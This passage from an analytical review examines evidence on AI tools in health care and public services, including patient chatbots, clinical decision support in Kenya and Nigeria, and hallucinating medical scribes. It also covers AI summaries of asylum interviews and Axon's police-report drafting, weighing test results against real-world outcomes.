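Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the result. They gave the models 236 MedQA exam questions about the same conditions. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did when using them. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while participants using it scored below 20%. An exam question supplies the facts and a list of options, so it tests neither of the steps at which participants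 lost information.

Simulated users did not predict the result either. The team had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, and it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of them, far more often than real people did. Its results also varied much less than theirs. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, it chose the right service either every time or never. How often it named a relevant condition in a given case was unrelated to how often real people did.

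The participants were not ill, and fear might make real patients more or less careful. The cases were common conditions, which the NHS website covers well, so the chatbot might have compared better on a rare disease. All three models are long out of date. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests but consider it unclear whether their users would do better.

### Whether newer models ask for the missing facts

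Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested more recent models, though without human users. They use the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's first vague complaint and a problem that a clinician can act on. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a 1975 study that the paper cites, a doctor's diagnosis from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new outpatients.

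In July 2026 the researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four scripted cases. In one, the patient first writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". Over the next three messages the patient mentions a "sugar problem", a skipped injection, strange breathing and a plan to go to sleep, which together suggest diabetic ketoacidosis. In 9 of 12 first replies across the four cases, the models gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. None of the models' first replies to the vomiting patient asked about long-term illness or regular medication.

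The models had the medical knowledge, since all three recognised the danger and recommended more urgent care once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin. They were also more cautious from the start when the first message sounded alarming, as in "chest hurt".

The team then added a short instruction for the model to ask the most important questions first, correct risky plans, recommend a suitable level of care and write a summary for a clinician. The number of first replies that gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions fell from 9 of 12 to none. But a scripted patient reveals the important facts whether or not the model asks for them, so for two of the cases the researchers had another model play a patient who only answered questions. The long car journey that could have caused a blood clot came up in all six conversations. Before the script disclosed the skipped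 insulin, the diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it.

Four cases with one run each are too few to show how often this happens, and the researchers scored the transcripts themselves. The models' final advice was usually cautious, so the study is not evidence that they generally miss emergencies. The risk is that a patient stops reading or never volunteers the decisive fact, which many of Bean and colleagues' participants left out. Newer models may therefore still lose information at the first step. The four-case study did not test the second step, because nobody had to choose between the model's suggestions. It does show that a product maker's instructions can change a consultation considerably.

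### Doctors who see a supporting citation

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested the expectation that doctors are better than the public at judging a model's suggestions, particularly if the product displays its sources. The participants were 46 physicians who work in dermatology. The researchers built CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines and a textbook and answers with citations. The physicians used a version that ran on Llama 4 Scout.

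Each of the 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported that answer and could change their own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one did worse.

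The benefit and the danger both depended on how the citations looked to the physician:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right and the physician was wrong: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA was wrong and the physician was right: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

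A cited passage can be about the right disease and drug without supporting the answer. Hospitals may buy a product with citations because they expect doctors to check them. These doctors did check them, but when they switched to a wrong answer, the passage often appeared to support it.

The second row covers only 48 decisions. The physicians' judgement also determined which column a decision fell into, so the figures show only an association. Physicians who already doubted their answer may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment to separate these explanations by pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only match the topic. Their study also had no group that took a second look at each question without CORA, and a second look alone might account for part of the overall gain.

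The gain was still substantial, with physicians correcting nearly five wrong answers for every right one they abandoned. But that ratio doesn't measure how well physicians resist wrong advice, so a hospital that tests such a product should report separately what its physicians do when the product is wrong.

### Fewer errors in Kenyan clinics

The strongest evidence of benefit in live care comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Penda built AI Consult, a product based on GPT-4o that reads the electronic record while the clinician works. It shows a green mark when it finds no problems, a yellow mark when the clinician may want to look at its advice, and a red alert that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but can then ignore.

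*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety audit from early 2024, in which Penda's quality team reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could score. By the rule of three, that result is still consistent with unsafe advice in up to 3% of cases. The audit covered version 1, which gave feedback only when clinicians asked for it. Penda later rebuilt the product as version 2, which runs automatically.

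Between January and April 2025, Penda gave version 2 of AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After an initial month of adjustment, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it.

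In absolute terms, there was one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. Together with the percentages, these figures imply that the reviewers saw a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, a useful improvement on a very high error rate. The reviewers often disagreed about what counted as an error (a kappa of 0.22 for treatment), but they did not know who had the tool, so this would tend to hide a difference rather than create one.

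Much of the benefit depended on how Penda introduced AI Consult. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made fewer errors in taking histories and choosing tests, but treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been due to chance. Penda watched clinicians at work and found that the tool was often too slow to be useful when many people used it at once, a problem that earlier testing had not revealed. It fixed the delay, appointed respected colleagues to coach others and told clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the other group, where the tool generated alerts but did not show them to clinicians.

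An infant died during the first month after a visit to a clinician with AI Consult. The tool had issued several red alerts that recommended checking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. These alerts would have counted as a success in a test of GPT-4o on the infant's notes, but Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts were not yet reliably visible. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after the invisible version had flagged the need for a closer examination. In its review, Penda judged both deaths potentially preventable and found no case in which AI Consult's advice had actively caused harm.

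OpenAI paid for the study and selected the physician reviewers, and seven of the 18 authors worked at the company. The ratings were blinded, which limits how much this could have influenced the result. The reviewers saw only the notes, which is a bigger problem. AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study a typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the apparent improvement in care may therefore be better record-keeping.

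### No clear difference in patients' outcomes

In Penda's routine calls about a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured outcomes on a larger scale almost immediately afterwards, in a cluster-randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The trial randomly assigned clinicians rather than individual patients, so all of a clinician's patients were in the same group. Of the 103 clinical officers, 52 had AI Consult.

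The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed 9,347. Researchers phoned them three and 14 days after the visit. A panel of Kenyan family physicians decided whether the treatment had failed, without knowing which patients had seen a clinician with the tool. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and having a missed diagnosis or another safety event. Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients whose clinician had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 whose clinician did not (2.0%).

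After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, although the raw rate was slightly higher. This is probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, and another contributed 90 with and 585 without. If failure is more common at some clinics than at others, the raw rates mix the effect of the clinic with that of the tool. The adjusted result was not statistically significant either, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. The trial's best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

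A large reduction is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible. The trial gives much less information about rare harms. Fourteen patients with the tool and 17 without it died or were hospitalised. The paper's summary describes the assistance as safe, but its discussion more accurately states that the trial could not detect rare severe events and that finding no difference does not establish equal safety.

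The panel again rated the notes higher with the tool, including their diagnoses and treatment plans. Prescribing changed less. Clinicians with AI Consult were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly for patients with fever, although there were too few such patients to rule out a real difference. Spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model.

### Why better decisions may not show up

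Most patients in a primary care clinic recover within two weeks even if the clinician makes a mistake. Other mistakes take years to cause harm, so a patient whose high blood pressure goes untreated will probably feel fine on day 14. A better plan helps only if the clinician adopts it and the patient can afford the medicine and takes it. In a review of 1,000 red alerts from the trial, the panel considered 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%.

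Some outcome measures can make worse care look better. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who were given inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. Patients who expect an antibiotic may go elsewhere if they don't get one.

A rough calculation shows how much of an effect can disappear on the way from decision to outcome. AI Consult prevented about 5.5 diagnostic errors per 100 visits in the first study. Suppose that one in 20 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure. The failure rate would then fall by 0.275 percentage points, from 2.0% to 1.725%. The number of patients needed in each group to detect a fall from p₁ to p₂ is roughly

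7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Following the trial's own assumptions, the result has to be multiplied by 1.5, because patients of the same clinician resemble each other, and then increased to allow for losing 10% of patients. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.725%, the total is about 126,000 patients.

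Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a much larger effect, a halving from 2% to 1%, and aimed for 9,000 patients. Detecting even a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, which is close to their best estimate, would have required about 36,000 patients by the formula. In simulations for the trial, detecting modest differences in rare events such as death and hospitalisation required over 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

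The sample-size gap is even wider for an affected community. If a group makes up 5% of patients, detecting the fall from 2.0% to 1.5% within that group would take a trial of about 720,000 people, or nearly two years of visits at Penda. Reviewing clinicians' decisions for that group needs far fewer patients, because errors are much more common than treatment failures, but it is unclear whether the reviewers can recognise a good decision from the notes.

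### Doctors who met the same patients

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) examined that difficulty in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers, who have a three-year diploma, saw 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. A language model then commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A doctor at the clinic independently examined the same patient and provided the actual treatment, so neither of the health worker's plans affected the patient's care. The doctor later rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which. Because of a labelling error, only the later visits could be used for this comparison, and about 450 of those had complete ratings.

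After receiving the model's feedback, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they reported that the model had helped them give better care in 95% of encounters. But the doctors found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the share in the revised plans was only 0.9 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The revised plans omitted a needed medicine slightly less often (by 2.5 percentage points) but included more tests that the doctors considered useless.

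Laboratory results were similar. The feedback led health workers to order 27 more tests for anaemia, one of which was positive, and 15 more for urinary infection, also with one positive. It also led to 30 fewer malaria tests at a time of year when malaria was rare, which was mostly beneficial. In one case the model advised confirming malaria with a positive test before treatment. The health worker removed the test but kept the malaria drug, and the patient did have a positive result.

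Three senior academic doctors, who had not met the patients, then reviewed the notes for 59 of them. They judged that the model's feedback reduced the share of plans with an error by 15.8 percentage points, while the doctors on site saw a reduction of 3.6 points for the same patients. With so few patients, the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap. The groups also disagreed about which plan would do less harm, as the academics clearly preferred the revised plans and the doctors on site did not.

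Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics may have better understood the long-term danger, while the doctors on site may have known that a patient had come about something else and was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. Neither group is obviously right, and the 59 patients were not a random sample. The result still calls for some caution about the error reductions at Penda, because the reviewers in that study also worked from notes. It doesn't disprove them, since the products, training and clinics differed and Penda's clinicians had weeks of coaching.

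The Kano study also measured how well people filter a model's advice. The model made almost four suggestions per patient, and 53% of them would have brought the plan closer to the doctor's, compared with 58% of the suggestions that health workers followed. The health workers' ability to reject bad advice was therefore only a weak safeguard, as it was for the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study when a citation looked convincing. Giving the model the doctor's description of the patient instead of the health worker's helped a little. Its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the doctor's.

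### The care people would otherwise get

Comparing an AI product with an ideal doctor can mislead, because many patients have no such doctor. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the wealthy countries of the OECD. Agweyu and colleagues also cite an estimate that 60% of the deaths that health care could have prevented in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who did reach the health system. When reviewers find errors in more than half of treatment plans, a product that makes mistakes may still leave patients better off. Delaying it until it is nearly perfect would also harm patients, because errors it could have prevented would still occur.

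This argument identifies the right comparison, which is the one randomised studies make, but it does not establish what they will find. On the current evidence, AI Consult probably reduces errors in Penda's clinics, may modestly reduce treatment failures, and costs very little to run. That is a reasonable case for continuing to use it there with monitoring. The health workers in Kano started from a similarly high error rate but gained little from the model's feedback, so a high error rate does not guarantee that such a tool will help.

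Patients and clinics without a language model also usually have other sources of help. Bean and colleagues' control group mostly used a search engine and the NHS website, and they understood their condition better than the people with a chatbot. The same chatbot might have helped someone without a reliable health website in their own language, but the study did not test this. Before it had any language model, Penda added simple rule-based reminders to its records. Together with other quality work, these raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. A large trial in Nigeria, cited by Abaluck and colleagues, found that posting one additional doctor to a public clinic improved patients' outcomes. A doctor costs far more than four cents a patient, so a health service would need to compare what each option achieves for the same money.

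It is hard to predict whether the Kenyan results would carry over to clinics with fewer resources. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the benefit might be greater where care is worse, because Penda already audits its clinicians and has less left to improve. However, in the first study, diagnostic and treatment errors clearly fell only after Penda had fixed the software, coached its staff and tracked their use of the alerts. A rural public clinic with a slow connection and no quality team may make more errors but be less able to prevent them.

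The comparison with existing care also has to be made for each group of patients. One of Penda's clinicians asked for AI Consult to follow current guidelines for pregnant women. A separate safety report described a patient in the first three months of pregnancy who received a medicine she should not have had, and AI Consult gave no useful warning. One request and one report do not show that AI Consult serves pregnant women worse than other patients. Penda could find out by having reviewers rate a few hundred visits by pregnant women, with and without the tool, which should be enough to reveal a large difference.

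## Studies of products used by public services

A patient who distrusts a chatbot can stop using it, but someone claiming asylum cannot opt out of the software that summarises their interview and may never learn that it exists. Public bodies usually test such software first, in a pilot or as part of a purchase, and auditors and campaigners can sometimes obtain the results. These cases are therefore the best place to look for the decision gap, meaning the release of a product despite a bad test result.

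### Sentences that nobody spoke

Alberta's hospital scribe and Nabla's commercial one both run on versions of OpenAI's speech model Whisper. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research archive on aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. In 38% of these cases, or roughly 50 clips, the invented text was harmful in itself, for example because it added violence or implied a false authority. Whisper invented text more often for people who paused for longer, as people with aphasia often do, because it tends to fill silence with text.

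The usual score for a speech engine barely registers this fault:

word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) / words actually spoken

In a hypothetical test of 100 clips with 20 words each, Whisper adds a ten-word sentence to one clip. The word error rate rises by 10/2,000, or half a percentage point, whether the added sentence is harmless or violent, so it doesn't show how harmful the error is. A small test can also miss invented text entirely. If Whisper invents text in 1% of clips, a hospital that checked 100 clips would have a 37% chance of seeing no invented text (0.99^100) and a 68% chance of seeing none of the harmful kind.

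Later researchers tested Whisper on recordings without speech, where the right transcript is blank. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a hallucination rate of 40.3% for Whisper large-v3, from Barański and colleagues' *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). The output was often stock subtitle-style phrases or applause markers. Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured a rate of 86.9% for the same version on a different set of clips in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026). They cut the rate to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal activity, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

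Neither figure is comparable with the 1%, because a consultation is mostly speech, and none of these figures is the error rate of a finished scribe. The two figures do show that a product maker can reduce the fault. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) suggests that reviewers can usually recognise invented text and remove it. That is probably true of invented applause in the middle of a consultation, but much less true of an invented symptom that the patient could plausibly have had.

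### Twenty scribes with errors, all approved

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, tested finished AI scribes in a competition to choose products that doctors could buy from April 2025. It gave every bidder the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals from two health organisations judged the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports their findings for the 20 vendors that won approval. Twelve scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine added false information, such as a referral for therapy or the statement that there were "no masses found". Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two consultations.

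Two recordings are too few to estimate an error rate, and one drug name that was hard to hear might explain most of the 12 mistakes. The test may also have made the scribes look more accurate than they are. Vendors produced the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited them, but they could still have run a recording several times and submitted the best result.

Ontario's scoring of AI scribes gave accuracy 20 of the 530 points, controls against bias 10, and a presence in Ontario 159. Vendors needed 371 points to pass, with no minimum on any single criterion, so a scribe with no points for accuracy, bias or security could still have passed with 437. Vendors only had to describe their procedures to earn the points on bias, so the evaluation did not show how well the scribes handled different accents. Ontario is a clear example of the decision gap, since the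 evaluators recorded the scribes' errors but the scoring rule gave those errors almost no effect on the result.

HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* quotes the responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, who replied that the errors came up in testing and not in use with doctors. The audit did not find injured patients, but buyers run such tests to predict how a product will perform with patients, and these errors were a reason to expect mistakes. Crawford also said, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026), that practitioners will always review the notes. Doctors had guidelines telling them to do so, but the AI scribes were not required to make them confirm that they had.

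Supply Ontario has agreed to set minimum scores in future and to look into mandatory confirmation. It refused to give accuracy more weight because it considers the combined weight of its mandatory and technical criteria appropriate. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, a group of Ontario doctors who use scribes argued that the hallucinations were a less significant finding than the agency's reliance on vendors' unchecked statements about their own products.

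Similar errors have turned up in live use in England. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a warning from the patient watchdog Healthwatch England, and noted that none of the 27 scribes in use has to meet the rules for medical devices. *La transcription automatique en ses limites* (Guillaud, 2026) reported that patients often spotted the mistakes themselves. It also cites the researcher Charlotte Blease, who considers errors more likely when several people are in the room, when the patient's history is complicated or when the patient speaks little English. Patients who read little English would also find it harder to spot a mistake in the notes.

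### Transcription in social work

Social workers write about people who may be unable to object. By early 2026, 85 local authorities in the UK were using AI transcription in social care, according to Ada Lovelace Institute research that CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites. The institute's researchers interviewed 39 social workers across 17 authorities who had used the tools, as well as senior staff who bought or evaluated them. The interviews took place in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), which advises on social care law.

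Many of the social workers welcomed the time they saved. *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026), written for the institute, accepts that the tools could give them considerably more time with people in their care. But the researchers also heard of invented content and bias. Browne Jacobson's summary, *AI transcription in social work records* (2026), says care organisations were not fully assessing or reducing these problems. CARE reports that some official records contained false warnings that a person was thinking of suicide.

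The extract in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* reports that social workers took full responsibility for what the tools wrote, but differed widely on how reliable the tools were and what a human check should involve. Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* adds that they could face "professional or legal repercussions" for the errors. A council that chooses a tool may therefore leave most of the risk to an employee who had no part in the choice.

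Interviews can reveal that a kind of error occurs and why colleagues check for it differently, but not how often it occurs, because interviewees can only describe errors that somebody noticed. The interviewees were staff, and the families in the records might have found other mistakes. Even if a transcript is accurate, the summary based on it may describe men and women differently, as Rickman found for one model in an experiment with care notes.

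In September 2026, Hilborne's *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* reported a warning that the tools were affecting the integrity of social workers' documents and posed "significant risks" for family justice. Two months later, the Department for Education issued guidance for England, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026). The accompanying press release, the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), promotes wider use. Because the guidance is not legally binding, councils can still adopt a tool after measuring only the hours it saves.

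### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, decides whether people who claim asylum may stay. The transcript of a claimant's interview can run to 50 pages or more, and in 2024 the ministry tested a language model that summarises it. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week phases, in which 60 and then 45 caseworkers used the tool and 15 worked without it. Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it, and removed 9% for being inaccurate or leaving information out.

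The caseworkers with summaries got through the transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. A check on a sample of decisions found similar quality in both groups. In a survey, six of the 26 users who answered (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries. The numbers were too small to test fully whether the tool affected some groups of claimants differently. The evaluation recommended fixing the tool's limitations before a full rollout and monitoring its accuracy closely afterwards.

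Foxglove, a British campaign group, objected to the evaluation's description of 9% as a small proportion. At the end of 2024, 90,686 cases were waiting for a first decision, and 9% of those is about 8,200.

The pilot also tested a different product from the one caseworkers later received. In the pilot, a specialist read every summary and removed the bad ones, so the result on decision quality applies to summaries that had been screened. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) describes what replaced this screening after the rollout in April 2026, based partly on the ministry's replies to information requests.

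| | Pilot, 2024 | After the rollout, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that specialists checked | All | 203, perhaps 0.3% |
| Reasons to fail a summary | Inaccurate, or information missing | Not useful for getting to know the case, or a score of 2 or below for consistency |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22% (45 of 203) |

Another 139 summaries passed, which leaves 19 unaccounted for. The two failure rates are not directly comparable, because the reasons for failing differ. Under the newer rule, a summary can fail for being unhelpful. A summary that omits the most important facts loses marks for relevance, but a low relevance mark cannot make it fail. If the 203 were a random sample, between about 17% and 28% of all summaries would fall short of the ministry's standard.

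This is a component gap because the ministry removed the check on every summary, and a decision gap because it knew from the pilot that the model made errors. There may also be a version gap. The Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which revealed much of this, describes the tool as built on an OpenAI model. But no published government document names the model, so outsiders can't tell whether it is still the one used in the pilot.

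The ministry relies on its caseworkers to catch what the specialists don't see. In April 2026, a member of Parliament asked how it would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris, then the responsible minister, replied in *Asylum* (2026) that the tool only aids casework and cannot decide a claim. Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. The ministry has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. If there were only 10,000 and 22% were faulty, caseworkers would have had 2,200 to report. They may have noticed many of these without reporting them, but the number of reports does not measure the error rate.

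Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript, but ministers say they still read everything. His argument goes slightly too far, because someone who already knows the outline of a case may read the full record faster and just as carefully. The pilot did not record how carefully caseworkers read. In interviews, they said the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but people are often poor judges of what influenced them.

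Claimants can correct the record of their interview, but they cannot help find errors in the summary because they do not see it, and the ministry doesn't tell them that AI was used in their case. A legal opinion that EIN reported in March 2026 stressed that such tools give the decision-maker new text rather than just indexing the existing record. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the borders inspector asked the Open Rights Group for more information in October while planning next year's inspections. The ministry has promised updated evaluations.

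### Police reports

Draft One is a product from Axon, an American company that also sells storage for body camera footage. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to turn the transcript into a first-person report with gaps for the officer to fill in. The officer edits the draft and takes responsibility for it.

Axon's *Examining Quality and Bias* (2024) describes two tests for racial bias, each using 382 sample reports. In the first, the transcripts differed only in the word used for the suspect's race. In the second, the transcripts didn't mention race, and the team grouped the reports by the race given on the official form. Neither test found a statistically significant difference in how complete the drafts were, how well they matched the transcript or how many incriminating words they used. The announcement doesn't give the size of the differences,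 so readers can't tell how large a bias the tests might have missed.

Both tests also started from a transcript, so they would have missed any speech recognition mistakes. This matters most for speakers of African American English, whose speech such software transcribes much less accurately, as Stanley (2024) points out in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*. Stanley works for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which opposes the use of these products.

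In Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*, 24 outside experts rated 59 reports that officers had written alone and 59 that they had written with Draft One, without knowing which were which. The Draft One reports scored higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97 out of 5) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75), and about the same for completeness, neutrality and objectivity. The rating form had no question about whether the report was true, which is a serious gap because a court may rely on these reports.

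According to the ACLU, independent researchers later had 92 senior officers rate the accuracy and overall quality of 80 reports, 20 of them written with Draft One. The officers could not tell which reports were written with Draft One, but they rated those reports lower for accuracy (p = 0.038), by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th. Ratings of overall quality did not differ reliably between the two groups of reports.

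Both studies compared five qualities. If there were no real differences, five independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 about 23% of the time. A common correction for this lowers the threshold to 0.01, at which neither the lower accuracy nor Axon's two advantages (p = 0.033 and 0.019) would be significant. The raters also judged the text, and comparing it with the camera footage would test accuracy much more directly.

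Draft One doesn't keep its drafts, so nobody can use past reports to see what officers corrected. An Axon manager explained that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee compared the product to a word processor, because officers don't have to save every draft they type. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group, answers that a typed draft has one author, while a Draft One report combines text from Axon's software with an officer's changes. If a report contains a falsehood, the record will not show whether the officer or the software introduced it.

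Police forces have also declined some of the protections Axon offers. Draft One can insert an absurd sentence, such as one about a flying squirrel, to check that officers read the draft, but Axon's chief executive said most agencies would not use this feature. By default, Draft One does not work for felonies or arrests. Axon executives said agencies were rapidly removing this limit, and that most agencies already using the product applied it to all incidents. This resembles a decision gap, although the deployer sets aside a safeguard rather than a test result. The prosecutor's office in King County, which includes Seattle, refuses any report written with AI.

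### How an error outlasts the conversation

Suppose a mother tells a social worker that she is thinking of ending her tenancy, and the tool writes that she is thinking of ending her life. The social worker has three more visits that day and approves the note. A manager repeats the statement in a summary, and a risk assessment quotes the summary. A year later, a lawyer in the family court finds the statement in three documents and treats them as independent evidence, although all three rely on the same faulty transcript. If nobody kept the recording, the mother has no evidence of the error except her own word.

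Police reports can cause similar harm faster. Stanley notes that in minor cases, the report is often the only account besides the defendant's that prosecutors and judges have when deciding on charges, plea bargains and sentences.

Review reduces the number of such errors, but a long file gives them many chances to get through:

share of notes still wrong = share of drafts with an error × (1 − share of errors the reviewer catches)

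If 5% of drafts contain a serious error and the social worker catches 80% of them, 1% of notes still contain a serious error. A file with 50 notes has about a 40% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99^50).

Checking a draft is also harder than it sounds, because a social worker has to remember the visit or replay the recording. After weeks of good drafts, reviewers may naturally read more quickly. Chanda and colleagues found that even physicians who checked a product's citations often abandoned a correct answer when a citation looked convincing. Stanley adds that the draft can change what the reviewer remembers. He suggests that officers first dictate their own account for software to transcribe, to preserve a recording of what they remember.

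None of these studies counts the people harmed by false records. To do that, researchers would have to find a false sentence in a record, show that an official relied on it and work out what the official would have decided without it. The Home Office's specialists checked summaries but did not trace their effect on individual claims, and Ontario's test used simulated patients.

### What services gain in time

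According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust*, Keir Starmer claimed as prime minister that AI tools could "almost halve the time social workers spend on paperwork". Measured savings are mostly smaller. At the Home Office, a tool that summarises transcripts saved 23 minutes per case according to caseworkers' own logs, but some caseworkers said in interviews that it had saved them very little because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from. A second tool, which searches country policy, saved 37 minutes per case.

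A randomised trial in one police department found that officers with Draft One wrote their reports no faster. The ACLU quotes Ian Adams, a criminologist who worked on the study of accuracy, summarising other independent studies. One found that a different AI tool added 18.5 minutes per incident. Another found that AI clinical scribes saved about 13 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled appointments but did not reduce work after hours.

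Some of the saved time may come from checking less. Replaying a one-hour visit takes an hour, which is longer than any of the time savings above. Links from each sentence of a summary to the matching part of the transcript would make checking much faster, but the Home Office's designers left them out of the pilot to keep the tool simple.

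## Case reports and lawsuits

A case report describes one failure in detail, including who used the product, what output it gave and what happened next. Doctors publish such reports when a patient reacts badly to a drug, and other researchers then look for the same reaction in larger groups. One well-documented case proves that a failure is possible and can show how it happened, but it doesn't show how common the failure is and often doesn't establish whether the product caused the injury.

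### Tessa

Psychologists built the chatbot Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. Good evidence supported the chatbot. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention*, by Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues, describes a randomised trial of it with women at high risk of an eating disorder. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that 352 women received the chatbot and 348 went on a waiting list. Their average age was 21, and 84.6% were white.

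Worries about weight and shape fell more among the women given the chatbot than among those on the waiting list, by about 0.2 standard deviations at both three and six months. Their odds of staying free of an eating disorder were 2.37 times those of the waiting-list group at three months and 2.13 times at six. The chatbot made no difference to depression, anxiety or acceptance of thinness as an ideal. These benefits are modest, and a waiting list is a weak comparison, but few products in this field have any randomised evidence.

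The version in the trial could only send replies that people had written in advance. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team still had to review up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users over six months, looking for replies that had gone wrong and writing new ones. The most common problem was that users wrote things the designers had not expected. When one user told Tessa that she hated her appearance and had no friends, it answered, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!"

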